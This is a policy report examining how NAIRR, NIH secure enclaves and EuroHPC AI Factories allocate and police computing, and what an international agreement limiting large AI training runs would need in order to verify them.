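The applicants cite their own recent work, in which training the model once on the same data took roughly 500 GPU-hours on an A100. On an H100, at about twice the speed, one run takes 250 hours. A reviewer can then check the total:

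200 runs × 250 GPU-hours = 50,000 GPU-hours

The request also explains the number of runs in each group, which the weak request for 72,000 GPU-hours did not. The first two tasks need about 40 runs each to try different models and datasets. The third needs more because it searches thoroughly for the best training settings, and the scalability tests need fewer because they only measure computing performance.

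Even the good request leaves a question open. If all 200 runs fit into the GPU-hours, it is unclear what the Gaudi chips are for. The applicants say they will split the work between the two machines, and another calculation fits that better. Half the runs would take place on A100s, at 500 hours each, and the other half on Gaudi chips, at 250 hours each:

100 × 500 = 50,000 GPU-hours

100 × 250 = 25,000 Gaudi hours

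Purdue offers both A100s and H100s. A reviewer who wants to prevent waste may not mind which chip is meant, since the amounts are reasonable for either. The difference matters for a treaty because an H100 has about three times the peak speed of an A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so an inspector would need to know the chip before approving the award.

The subject of the research would be a bigger problem, because half of the GPU-hours are for "efficient transformers" and Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts methods that would dramatically reduce the computing needed for general-purpose AI. The sample does not name the model, which may be a specialised scientific one, and the improvement might be small. A treaty reviewer would have to ask what the model is and how much computing the method would save. Under NAIRR's criteria, the applicants only had to explain why they needed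 100 runs.

If inspectors counted the search for the best settings as one training run, as the draft does, those 100 runs would also be large enough to need approval. On A100s at 40% utilisation, 25,000 GPU-hours supply about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly above the draft's threshold for approval. The same hours on H100s would supply about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Another sample labelled excellent involves no training at all. The applicants run a public data service and want to use an OpenAI model to answer visitors' questions. Each month they expect to send it 50 million tokens (short pieces of text) at $5 per million, and receive 75 million at $15 per million. They put the monthly cost at $1,335, but the correct sum is $1,375:

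(50 × $5) + (75 × $15) = $1,375

An error of $40 a month, or 3%, hardly matters to a programme that allocates computing, but a 3% error in a FLOP estimate could put a project on the wrong side of a treaty threshold. Inspectors would therefore want software to check the arithmetic.

### Start-up projects and courses

Start-up projects, with their two-week review and three-month limit, need much less evidence than full requests, because the award is meant to produce that evidence. The programme caps the size of the award, and applicants may add one page to the online form. Groups use the award to install their software and time a series of small runs, from which they estimate how much computing the whole project will need. Start-up awards can also support research in their own right. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* includes one for KnotGym, a 3D simulation environment for testing spatial reasoning.

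This route could help with verification. If the flood group's test showed that one training run takes 100 GPU-hours on a particular machine, an inspector could later check the full project against that figure. Eighty jobs of about 100 GPU-hours each would fit the declared plan but would not prove that the group followed it, as the example of the language model trained in 80 stages shows. The test would be more useful if the group saved the code and data so that an inspector could repeat it.

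Courses have their own criteria, including whether the teacher is ready and whether the request matches what NAIRR offers. In the sample that Dahan and colleagues provide, a class of 150 students spends ten hours a week on a large GPU for two weeks:

150 × 10 × 2 = 3,000 GPU-hours

This is less than half the flood group's award, but it has far more users. The supporting documents list collaborators and teaching assistants by name, while the sample request gives only the number of students. Licensing each student would be slow and probably pointless at 20 GPU-hours each. An agreement could instead license the teacher and limit the hours per student.

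### No published upper limit

NAIRR publishes no fixed maximum for a full request, but its general rules require a justification. The instructions of September 2025 cap only start-up awards, and those of January 2026 did not add a limit for research projects. Neither NSF's announcement of the operations centre nor Bruch's account of it mentions one. The lack of a published maximum does not commit NAIRR to considering requests of any size, and individual providers could still limit the use of their own machines.

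In practice the size of the machines sets a limit. The largest group of H100-class chips on the programme's January 2026 list is TACC's Vista, with 608. Running all of them for a year would take

608 × 8,760 hours ≈ 5.3 million GPU-hours.

The sample request for 50,000 GPU-hours is about 1% of that. The five university centres on the list had 1,360 chips of this class in total. No project could have had them all, because other programmes use the same machines and it would be technically difficult to combine distant centres for one training run.

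Even a limit on each award would not be enough for a treaty, because researchers may have several NAIRR projects at once and can apply for supplements to each. Some of the same machines are also available through ACCESS, NSF's older programme for sharing supercomputers. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* says that its researchers can run a NAIRR project in parallel with work under ACCESS. An inspector would therefore have to add up the computing from every programme to know how much a group had.

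### The reported track for thousands of GB200s

The practical limit could soon be much higher. Granted's blog post describes a Deep Partnership that gives selected teams access to "thousands of GB200 GPUs" at NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas. The GB200 combines Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, with an ordinary processor. If the post is accurate, these would be by far the largest federal allocations in NAIRR.

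TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) describes Horizon, the facility's main supercomputer, as having 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, and Yarbrough's *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (2026) reported in November that the first researchers had access. Neither mentions a NAIRR track. In spring 2026 TACC offered only one route to Horizon, for large-scale science in general, and planned others for later. The early users include teams in fields such as earthquake modelling and astronomy that helped design the machine by adapting their software for it.

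Two sources suggest that NAIRR users will eventually get time on Horizon. A presentation by Schopf (2026) lists NAIRR researchers among the facility's key future users, and TACC's director told Bruch that the facility will provide the computing that NAIRR users need "for discovery at scale". This makes Granted's report plausible, but NSF and TACC have not confirmed the track in their announcements, and the blog post gives no source for it. It is therefore too early to count the track among NAIRR's rules.

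Confirmation would matter a great deal for an agreement. Yarbrough gives Horizon's speed as 20 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, or 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. This figure probably assumes a method of skipping zeros that most training runs cannot use, and without it the speed would be about half as high. Suppose a team received 2,000 of the chips and ran them at 40% utilisation:

2,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s

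At that rate the team would take just under six days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues bans training. A project would no longer need many awards or a whole year. The programme could keep reviewing smaller requests as it does now, but before giving anyone thousands of these chips, it would need a separate decision on the largest training run allowed.

### What the operations centre has kept

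So far the operations centre has announced no changes to eligibility, the six criteria or the size of requests. NSF designed the handover to be gradual, so the teams that ran review and allocation during the pilot continue to do so at first, while the centre coordinates with them. One of the centre's leaders, Maytal Dahan of TACC, also presented the January 2026 instructions.

The first visible change will be a new application website, which should replace the pilot's within twelve months, by about September 2027. The centre must also submit a plan by then for managing allocations and user support, and can either keep the existing teams or propose a different arrangement. Any transfer must take at least six months after NSF approves it, and NSF wants the process finished by about September 2028.

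NSF also expects the centre to set security requirements for users and resources. Stricter vetting would most likely come from these requirements, although the call for bids does not specify the checks. The centre's suggested measures of success are mostly about growth and output, such as the number of users, patents and new companies, and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR. A centre judged on these measures would have little reason to turn down a promising project on more efficient training unless an agreement or a law required it to.

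NSF could use the new application form to prepare for an AI agreement with little extra work. Applicants already calculate their GPU-hours, so NSF could also ask them to name the chip, estimate the largest single training run in FLOP and identify any existing model they plan to adapt. Reviewers would not need to judge the answers yet. After a year or two, the government would know how many academic projects a given compute threshold would affect.

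## Company contributions to NAIRR and the enforcement of conditions

Companies and non-profits supply a large part of NAIRR's resources. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reported at the pilot's launch that private contributions would probably match those of federal agencies, at tens of millions of dollars each. A project on a company's cloud has to follow the company's terms as well as NAIRR's, and the company holds most of the evidence of what the project did.

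### What companies give

Nvidia pledged $30 million over two years, according to its *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*. Fierce Sensors reported that $24 million of this was computing on DGX, Nvidia's AI computing platform. Microsoft's *Broadening AI innovation* (2024) promised $20 million in credits for Azure, its cloud service, and access to AI models. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, had joined later with one million GPU-hours on H100s. The table is based on the list that Dahan and colleagues showed to applicants in January 2026.

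| Kind of contribution | Contributors | Pledged amount, if stated |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | IBM and partners, Microsoft Azure, Voltage Park | Microsoft: $20 million; Voltage Park: 1 million GPU-hours |
| Cloud computing, "On Pause" | Nvidia DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud | Nvidia: $30 million, including software |
| Special training hardware | Cerebras | – |
| Use of finished models | Anthropic, Groq, OpenAI, SambaNova | – |
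| Tools and software | Databricks, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Lexset, OpenMined, Weights & Biases | – |

Only Voltage Park's pledge is in a unit that converts easily into training compute. At 40% utilisation it comes to

1,000,000 × 1.4 × 10^18 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

That would be enough for 125 awards like the flood group's. It is also slightly above the 10^24 FLOP ban threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so an agreement would have to prevent any single project from receiving most of it.

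Microsoft offers small projects virtual machines with at most four A100s or two H100s each, though a group can rent several for separate jobs. Selected larger projects get A100s with fast connections between machines, which suit training big models. Slow connections are one way inspectors might prevent large training runs, and Microsoft already decides which projects get fast ones. However, it doesn't do this to prevent large training runs, and it prefers projects that can start immediately and keep the chips fully busy.

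### Who decides where a project runs

NAIRR's reviewers judge a proposal before the matching committee looks for a machine. Every resource provider has a representative on that committee, so companies take part in placing projects on their own hardware. Voltage Park's staff also help NAIRR's staff find suitable resources for researchers. The published steps do not include a company veto, but contributions are voluntary, so NAIRR probably could not make a company accept a project it did not want.

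Federal officials set the general policy. A management office with members from several agencies recruits the companies and writes the rules for partners and awards, according to the NAIRR Pilot. A separate working group runs the reviews and coordinates reports on how much computing the projects use. Companies, like other providers, can then add conditions for their own services.

Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from non-government partners during matching. This protects a group that has an unpublished idea and doesn't want a possible competitor to read three pages about it. The protection is limited, because NAIRR publishes the title and abstract of every successful project. A group that asks only for government-funded resources also gives up the chance of an offer from a company.

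A newer route, CloudBank, makes the boundary between government and company resources less clear. It is a broker run with NSF's support that lets researchers spend public money on commercial clouds. If NAIRR counts CloudBank as a government resource, a group could keep its proposal from Google during matching and still run its experiments in a Google data centre.

### Deep Partnerships

Companies have much more influence over Deep Partnerships. Eligibility and proposal format are similar to those for ordinary research requests. Michael and Middelkoop told applicants in September 2025 that topics, deadlines, project lengths and review vary by partnership.

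Microsoft's offer of that year is the best documented. The University of Central Florida's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025) describes up to three projects with up to $3.5 million in credits each. *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*, from the health research network AIM-AHEAD, also lists $3.5 million but does not make clear whether this is per project. If it is, the three projects could have taken more than half of Microsoft's original pledge. Teams had six weeks to apply and about eight and a half months to spend the credits.

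Microsoft was open to all proposals but was particularly interested in drug discovery, new materials and chip design. Every team would get help from Microsoft's experts and access to Microsoft Discovery, the company's platform for AI agents in research. In return, the teams had to publish their results, share what they produced as far as possible and take part in interviews about their experience.

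These awards are large enough to matter under a strict agreement. At MIRI's figure of about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, $3.5 million would buy more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Azure may charge more, though, and the teams also need credits for storage, simulations and running finished models.

The research topics could be a problem too. Microsoft Research's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025) lists among the finalists a project to let AI agents adjust OpenROAD, an open-source chip design tool. The team hopes to make the tool run three to ten times faster and improve its designs by 15–20%. Another finalist project would adapt existing models to chip design through further training. Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers AI chip design. It might allow a general design tool, but an inspector would have to ask which chips people could design with the tool.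 If the models in the second project were older than the agreement, their further training would also come under the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

A treaty reviewer would therefore have to join the selection early, because a refusal after a company has chosen a topic and assigned its engineers would waste time and money for everyone involved.

### The paused clouds

Nvidia DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud are listed under "On Pause" in both the September 2025 and January 2026 slides. Other names on the January list had been updated, so it was not simply a copy of the earlier one. Neither set includes a reason for the pauses. One likely explanation is that the contributions had run out, since ALCF had warned in its copy of the 2024 call that resources might leave the pilot once projects had claimed them. A company could also have paused for commercial reasons.

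Whatever the cause, Nvidia's cloud was unavailable about 20 months after the company promised two years of support. NSF had no comparable substitute for some of what the cloud provided. When NSF invited bids for the operations centre, one of its officials called the contributions of companies and other agencies "critical".

NAIRR researchers can still use Amazon's and Google's clouds through CloudBank, which opened to NAIRR applicants on 5 December 2025. NSF's ACCESS programme lists CloudBank's four platforms as the Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft clouds. Researchers pay nothing because NSF supports the service (SDSC, 2025). By March 2026, Microsoft Research was also sending new Azure applicants to CloudBank.

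Whether computing time is donated or bought would matter for an agreement. A government that pays for cloud time can make inspection a condition of the contract, but a company that donates it can withdraw if it objects to inspection. A research tier that relied on donations might therefore shrink just when the rules became stricter. If NSF bought the time instead, it would probably get less computing for its budget.

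### What would happen after a breach

Suppose the flood group has its 8,000 GPU-hours at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, and a student in the group uses half of those hours to train a language model for a friend's startup.

ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) has the fullest written rules. It allows people to use a machine only for work consistent with the goals of the approved request. They may not use it for financial gain or share their accounts, and the research must be intended for publication. The student has broken at least the first two rules. Some clauses mention only awards made by ACCESS, so they may not all bind a project whose only award is from NAIRR. NCSA's own terms apply to everyone with an account there.

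The centre's staff could see which account started the job, how many chips it used and for how long. They would have no particular reason to compare the job with the proposal unless the job looked strange or the group complained that hours were missing from its allocation. The group's professor is better placed to notice a mismatch. ACCESS makes project leaders responsible for vetting their members, making sure they follow the policy and removing people who should no longer have access. But a professor who reports a student may lose the whole group's allocation.

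Under NCSA's rules, NCSA, the project leader and the organisation that granted the access, such as NSF, can each suspend or end the student's access. This is a good arrangement for serious cases, because NCSA can act within minutes without waiting for a committee.

It is less clear who would tell NSF. Users must immediately report security breaches and stolen or misused passwords, but to ACCESS's security team rather than to NSF. The student used a valid account, so there may be no security breach to report. ACCESS promises to report illegal activity to the authorities, but training a model outside a project's approved purpose is not normally a crime. The policy does not oblige the professor or the centre to tell NSF that a project's purpose has changed. NSF could still find out through the working group that coordinates usage reports, or through ACCESS's *NAIRR Pilot Ticketing System*, which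 has a category for requests from resource providers, but only if someone decided to raise the matter.

The penalty is also mild by treaty standards. A user who breaks the rules may lose the use of ACCESS and the providers' machines. That is serious for a doctoral student, but it would hardly deter a government or a well-funded company that had already obtained its model.

### The same breach in a commercial cloud

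If the group had received a CloudBank award instead, the student would have found the training easier to start. A supercomputer puts jobs in a queue and usually limits how long each can run. ACCESS's *CloudBank Research* describes a service with no queue and no time limits, in which researchers start and stop machines themselves on the company's website. The award is in dollars, and CloudBank monitors the spending, charges it to the award and sends automatic alerts.

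An alert would tell the professor, perhaps on the first day, that the money was going faster than planned, but it might not stop the spending. The University of California, Santa Barbara, warns its cloud users in *Costs & Billing* that the companies' budget alerts only notify the customer. A treaty limit would need a hard stop, since a warning after the limit has passed is of little use if the model is already finished.

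Cloud terms may also address quite different risks. The Mass Open Cloud in Massachusetts, which has about 270 Nvidia GPUs, contributes credits up to a maximum quota. The data policy in AI Alliance's *Details on the Mass Open Cloud Usage* prohibits health records, other personal data and anything else that would require the cloud to take special precautions, such as classified files. It allows both the flood group's satellite images and a collection of old novels for training a language model. ACCESS's rule about the work's purpose would catch the student, at least on paper, but a rule about data would not.

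ACCESS requires researchers to accept the terms of any outside services they use, so they often have to follow those terms as well as ACCESS's own rules. Commercial cloud companies have little reason to ask what a paying customer is researching. To check this under an agreement, they would need the approved proposal and instructions on what to look for.

### Company records as evidence

Treaty inspectors would have good reason to be wary of records from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, which train large models of their own and would be among the companies watched most closely. One of them could log part of a secret training run as donated research time. A false entry the size of Voltage Park's gift could hide a run above 10^24 FLOP.

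Companies also have an interest in what researchers do. Nvidia said at the pilot's launch that it would use insights from researchers on its platform to improve its technology. This is ordinary product development, and many researchers may welcome it, but a university would not want a competitor to collect details of its unpublished methods in the name of verification.

On the other hand, a cloud bill can be better evidence than a report from the research group. A project leader writes the report from memory and notes, and has an interest in making the project look successful. An itemised bill shows which type of machine the group rented and for how long. For the flood group, it might show an eight-chip H100 machine running for 1,000 hours:

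1,000 × 8 = 8,000 GPU-hours

An inspector could estimate the group's training compute from this. The dollar total would not be enough, because the same money could buy storage, older chips or answers from an existing model. UCSB also mentions continuous audit logs in its cloud accounts, which could help identify the user who started a machine.

Bills are most credible when the buyer and seller have opposing interests. A company that sells time to NSF wants to charge for every hour, while NSF and CloudBank want to pay only for hours that researchers used. Donated time lacks this check because nobody loses money if the company overstates its gift. An agreement could require companies to send records of donated time to the operations centre, and ask each research group to confirm its own hours. To hide a large run as donated time, a company would then need researchers at several universities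 to confirm hours they had not used.

Even an accurate bill would not show what was trained on the machine, so inspectors would still need the saved code and data. They would also have to account for the other chips in the data centre. NAIRR's projects might use a few hundred chips out of tens of thousands, and the research records would not cover the rest.

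## Secure enclaves for sensitive research

Medical records and human genomes need more protection than an ordinary NAIRR project gets. Researchers who use them for AI often have to work in a secure enclave, a closed computing environment whose operators control who gets in, which data they use and what they take out. The US government also restricts what researchers may do with some models they train on such data. An AI agreement would need similar controls, though for different reasons.

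### NAIRR Secure

NAIRR Secure is the part of the pilot for research on sensitive data. OpenMined, a partner that builds software for working with private data, lists it as one of the pilot's four focus areas. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, lead it and are assembling privacy-preserving resources that can serve as examples.

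The two agencies probably share the job because NIH controls large collections of health and genetic data, while the Department of Energy has the supercomputers. They already work together at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The laboratory's computing centre, NCCS, says its CITADEL security framework supports projects from NIH and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

At least one project has used NAIRR Secure. OpenMined's *One Year In* describes a team that used it to develop models for writing cancer reports, which is difficult under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. But the team came from Oak Ridge, so the example does not show how easily an outside university could get access, or how many groups had got it by late 2026. Researchers can also apply to Oak Ridge directly for a project under CITADEL.

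### How a project moves through CITADEL

Oak Ridge's CITADEL framework adds a layer of security to an existing supercomputer, currently Frontier, so protected projects share its chips with other users. Oak Ridge first developed it to analyse health data from the Million Veteran Program. In *NCCS Introduces CITADEL Security Framework* (2021), OLCF, which runs the laboratory's largest machines, announced that it could also be used for other protected data, including technical data covered by US arms export rules.

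Suppose a genetics group wants to train a model that generates artificial genomes, which other scientists could use to test their software. Under the procedure in OLCF's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*, the group first submits a project request, which leads to peer review, an export control review and the necessary agreements. Each member then applies for an account. A username belongs to only one project, so someone who works on three protected projects has three usernames and three home directories.

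Members log in with a security token, from internet addresses that OLCF has approved, to a separate set of login computers. Neither these computers nor the chips that run members' jobs can reach the internet. This is inconvenient for AI researchers, who often download code as they work. If a group cannot avoid such downloads, OLCF may set up a folder that members can write to from outside the enclave but only read from inside it.

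The data is stored on a file system visible only to protected projects. When the genetics group submits a job, Frontier reboots the computers assigned to that job with a configuration that restricts their connections, and reboots them again when the job ends. OLCF also separates the projects from each other. Its *Citadel User Guide* gives the example of veterans' records and Medicare and Medicaid records, which are kept apart even though the same privacy law protects both.

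Files enter and leave through dedicated transfer computers. Users cannot log in to these, but they can send files through them with Globus, a transfer service. OLCF's instructions describe this route in detail but do not mention anyone checking what leaves. An agreement with the data's owner might require a check, but CITADEL's standard procedure is much stricter about entry than exit.

Treaty inspectors would care a great deal about what leaves an enclave, because a trained model can leave as a file. A model with 10 billion weights, the numbers that training produces, takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Someone would have to recognise such a file among ordinary scientific results and match it to an approved training run.

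### The NIST SP 800-171 standard

Many universities keep sensitive data on their own systems. The usual American security standard for these systems is SP 800-171, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CASC (2025), a coalition of academic computing centres, explains that NIST drew it from a longer catalogue, SP 800-53, to guide universities and businesses that handle sensitive but unclassified federal information. Contracts or data use agreements often make the standard binding. Universities with defence or NASA contracts have had to comply since 2018, and NIH extended the standard to users of its protected genomic data in January 2025.

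A university has to control who can use the system, encrypt the data, look for weaknesses and manage the risks from staff and suppliers. The requirements also cover a researcher's own workstation if it handles the data. They all concern protecting information, so a laboratory could meet them while training a model of any size.

Universities mostly judge their own compliance. The University of Kentucky's *Genomic Data Management*, a record of answers from two NIH webinars, describes a self-assessment followed by a required check box in the application for data. The lead researcher and an official who can sign for the university both confirm compliance. A university that falls short can still do so if it has a plan to fix the problems, and it does not have to send NIH the plan.

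Penn's *NIH Data Management and Access Requirements for Sharing Genomic Data* adds that NIH is "not currently planning to actively audit compliance". In *Strengthening Trust and Leadership* (Falvella, 2026), NIH's chief information officer mentions "regular audits" but does not specify whether they include universities. In March 2026, the ABCD Study's *NIST Attestation Language* (2026) still relied on promises, accepting plans to fix security gaps as compliance. The repositories that supply the data must have an independent review, so they face stricter outside checks than the universities that train models on it.

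### The NIH rule on trained models

A generative model can memorise and later reproduce parts of its training data, so someone who obtained the genetics group's model might recover pieces of a real person's genome. NIH addressed this risk in March 2025 by treating the model much like its training data.

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies generative models developed with controlled-access human genomic data, and the models' weights, as "data derivatives". Approved users may train such models if NIH has approved that use of the data, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users and may not keep them after the project closes. They may not enter the data into public AI tools.

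Approved users include the lead researcher, the senior staff named in the request, and the students, employees and contractors who work on the project under their supervision. A colleague at another university would need approval through that university before the group could send her the weights. The group could publish a paper about its model but could not post the model online, even though NAIRR normally expects its users to share their results openly. The group would have to delete the model once the project ended.

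NIH calls the restriction a temporary pause and has asked the public how researchers could share models safely. The restriction covers only generative models and genomic data. The standard terms for other kinds of data, in NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025), do not mention trained models. They require users to destroy all "copies and versions" of a dataset, and it is unclear whether a model counts as one. NIH (2025) has since proposed more consistent rules for data about research participants.

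NIH restricts models trained on protected genomes, regardless of the model's size. An agreement on large training runs would instead have to base its restrictions mainly on the size of the run. It could still borrow the idea that weights stay under control after training and may be shared only with named people.

### How NIH checks compliance

Most of the checks depend on paperwork from the researchers and their university. The Guidebook requires the following steps for controlled data:

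1. A professor or senior researcher submits a request with the research objectives, study design and analysis plan. The university confirms who the applicant is, and an NIH committee decides.
2. Approval lasts at most 12 months. To renew it, the researcher reports progress, publications, any intellectual property and any violations.
3. The university or the researcher must report a violation within 24 hours of identifying it and send a detailed account within three business days. NIH may investigate.
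4. At the end, the researcher and the university both sign that they have destroyed the data.

The penalties are heavier than those for misusing an ordinary computing award. NIH can cut off a whole institution from all NIH controlled data and can ask a court to enforce the agreement. A medical school with dozens of projects on such data would therefore have good reason to watch its own researchers.

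Repositories also have to log who downloaded data, from which address and how many bytes. The logs would help NIH trace a leak, but they do not record what happens on the university's own computers, including whether a student kept the genetics group's model on a portable drive. NIH would probably find out only if someone reported the student or the model turned up elsewhere.

An enclave would make claims of deletion more credible, since files have only one way out and the operator could record every transfer. But treaty inspectors might not want models deleted. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets inspectors demand copies of partly trained models, and a government that had just finished a prohibited run could delete the weights and call this good privacy practice. The enclave could keep a sealed copy until inspectors had finished. NIH's standard terms already let researchers keep data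 when a law requires it, so an exception for models would not be a big change.

### Keeping outsiders out

Enclaves already have much of what a research tier would need. Operators know who the users are, give each project its own space and control the routes in and out. The separation would also make it harder for several groups to train one model in turns, because they would have to move the model through the transfer computers each time.

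But enclaves are meant to keep data from outsiders, which would include treaty inspectors. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in six countries, including China, from its controlled data starting 4 April 2025. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, Chinese inspectors would have to approve training runs. A Chinese inspector working for an international body might not count as a Chinese institution, but showing her the data would defeat the purpose of the ban. Falvella describes foreign adversaries who combine health records with other data to track military movements, so NIH is unlikely to relax the ban for a rival's experts.

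Privacy law would be another obstacle. Many NIH datasets have a Certificate of Confidentiality, which forbids researchers from disclosing identifiable, sensitive information to anyone unconnected with the research. The Guidebook lists a few exceptions, including disclosures that federal law requires, other than in legal proceedings. Congress could perhaps use this exception to admit inspectors. But the patients agreed to medical research and may not have expected foreign officials to look at their records. Foreign access would be even harder to justify for the arms-related data that CITADEL also accepts.

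Exempting enclaves from inspection would be dangerous, because they can have a great deal of computing power. Frontier is an exascale machine, which means that it can perform at least 10^18 operations per second. If the whole machine trained one model at that speed, it would reach the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in

10^24 ÷ 10^18 = 10^6 seconds,

or less than twelve days. A government that wanted to hide such a run could call it cancer research and refuse to let anyone see the patients' records.

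### Inspection without the data

One could reply that inspectors do not need the records. They could look at metadata, such as when each job started and how many chips it used, and take their own measurements of power and network traffic. Some of the metadata is already public, because NIH requires repositories to publish the names of users and their institutions, the project dates and a summary of the research.

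For small projects this could work well. Even at an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the number of GPU-hours needed to reach the draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP is

10^22 ÷ (3,600 × 1,978 × 10^12) ≈ 1,400.

A project that used fewer hours could not have crossed the threshold, even if inspectors counted all its jobs as one training run. The inspectors would need a reliable count of chips and hours, but no access to the genomes. Frontier uses AMD chips, so it would need its own figure.

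Larger projects are much harder to check. A job's power use and network traffic might suggest that it was training a model, but no one has shown that these measurements could distinguish a model of human genomes from a language model of similar size and design. They would also be of little use in determining whether a small experiment tested a prohibited training method. Foreign inspectors could not rerun the job, because they would need the confidential data.

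An approved American could repeat the job inside the enclave, but a Chinese inspector would then have to trust the American's word. Another option is to send a checking program to the data and release only a short answer. OpenMined reports that NAIRR researchers have discussed a similar approach, "data visitation", for sharing private data between institutions. For a treaty, both governments would have to trust the program, and the United States would also have to be sure its answers revealed nothing about patients. It would also be hard to prove that the program had examined the real job and not a harmless copy prepared for inspectors.

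Artificial records might help with part of this. Inspectors could run the genetics group's code on invented genomes in the same format and measure how much computing the training takes. They could not reproduce the real model's weights, and the code might behave differently with the real data. An agreement could allow medium-sized projects on this evidence but still prohibit very large training runs on data that no inspector may see.

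## EuroHPC AI Factories: review that grows with the size of the request

A small European AI company can get 5,000 GPU-hours on a public supercomputer within two working days. If it wants more than 50,000, experts judge the proposal first, which takes about two weeks. EuroHPC JU publishes these size limits and decision times in advance. An agreement on AI training could similarly require more review for larger projects. But EuroHPC JU designed its system to hand out computing quickly, not to find dangerous projects.

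### The Joint Undertaking and its AI Factories

The EU created EuroHPC JU, which is based in Luxembourg, in 2018. The European Commission, more than 35 participating states and three private members sit on its governing board. A computing centre in each host country runs the supercomputer there, and EuroHPC JU allocates the EU's share of the computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* puts this share at 35% to 50%, depending on the class of machine. The host countries decide who uses the rest.

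An AI Factory is one of these centres that also offers AI developers services such as data storage, programming help and training. The European Union amended its regulation on EuroHPC JU in 2024 to make AI Factories part of the body's job, under the heading of "trustworthy and ethical AI". EuroHPC JU has selected 19 sites and 13 Antennas, which are national offices that offer support and remote access to an AI Factory's machine in another country.

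According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026), ten of the 19 factories were still waiting for their new machines in January 2026, and six were temporarily offering an older supercomputer, such as LUMI in Finland or Leonardo in Italy. A company with an AI Factory award may therefore get A100s or AMD chips. The machines already running had 30,324 GPUs in total, and three more systems were about to add 27,104. EuroHPC JU expects the largest factories to have around 25,000 AI processors each, while the planned AI gigafactories would have more than 100,000.

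### Who may apply

Eligibility depends on where an organisation is based and when EuroHPC JU acquired the machine. For machines acquired before 2020, EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories, including 17 outside the EU, such as Israel, Switzerland, Tunisia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Most of these countries qualify because they were associated with Horizon 2020, the EU's former research programme, meaning they took part in it by agreement. For machines acquired after 2020, an applicant's country must be in the EU or associated with one of the newer programmes, Horizon Europe or Digital Europe.

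A startup in Istanbul could therefore train a model on a supercomputer in Finland and take the weights home. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, Finland would be responsible for the chips, but the model would end up in Türkiye. An agreement that used EuroHPC JU's eligibility rules would need either to include both governments as members or to set a rule on where the weights may go.

LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* explains that the three industrial modes are free for small and medium-sized AI companies, including startups, and that other companies can pay for computing time. This rule keeps the largest technology companies out of the free modes, but it is a limited safeguard because a company's size is a poor guide to the size of the model it could train with several million free GPU-hours.

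### Playground and Fast Lane

Suppose a startup in Tallinn needs its own model to sell flood forecasts to insurers. It has never used a supercomputer, so it begins with Playground. Playground awards a fixed 5,000 GPU-hours on one machine for up to three months, according to *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, autumn 2025 slides from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

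The startup sends a brief application explaining why its project fits the call. EuroHPC JU checks that the company is eligible, and someone with technical knowledge checks that the work can run on the chosen machine. There is no competitive selection, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). The host centre then helps new users get started.

Fast Lane works much the same way for companies already experienced with such machines. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours, again on one machine for up to three months, and approval within four working days. The check is still only technical, so nobody scores the idea or compares it with other proposals.

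The slides from IT4Innovations start Fast Lane at 10,000 GPU-hours, which leaves a gap above the lower band's limit of 5,000. The official call gives only Fast Lane's upper limit. If the startup's tests show that it needs 8,000 hours, as the American flood group did, it has to fit its work into 5,000 or request 2,000 more than it needs. A few thousand extra GPU-hours do little harm to EuroHPC JU, which would lose more by disputing them than by granting them. Under an agreement, however, inspectors would want to know what happened to the hours the startup had not planned to use.

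### Large Scale

A year later the startup wants to train a much larger weather model and asks for 600,000 GPU-hours. It must now apply in the Large Scale mode, which covers awards of three, six or twelve months. It has to justify the amount and show that it can use that much. After a technical check, a panel called the AI Factory Industrial Innovation Group judges the proposal on innovation and impact.

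The panel decides within 10 working days of a cut-off date. There are normally two cut-offs a month, but *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, Granted's copy of the call with its own advice added, lists none between 31 July and 15 September 2026. An applicant that just missed the July date would have waited about two months for an answer.

The upper limit has changed, at least on paper. In autumn 2025 the slides from IT4Innovations gave a single maximum of 2.4 million GPU-hours. The current call sets a maximum for each machine instead, and its example is 4,644,864 GPU-hours on the accelerated part of MareNostrum 5 in Spain. It also limits how much of that machine a project can use each month, to 339,000 GPU-hours. The call concludes that the largest project would last at least 12 months, but the division gives a different answer:

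4,644,864 ÷ 339,000 ≈ 13.7 months

Since no award lasts longer than 12 months, the most a project could actually use is

12 × 339,000 = 4,068,000 GPU-hours.

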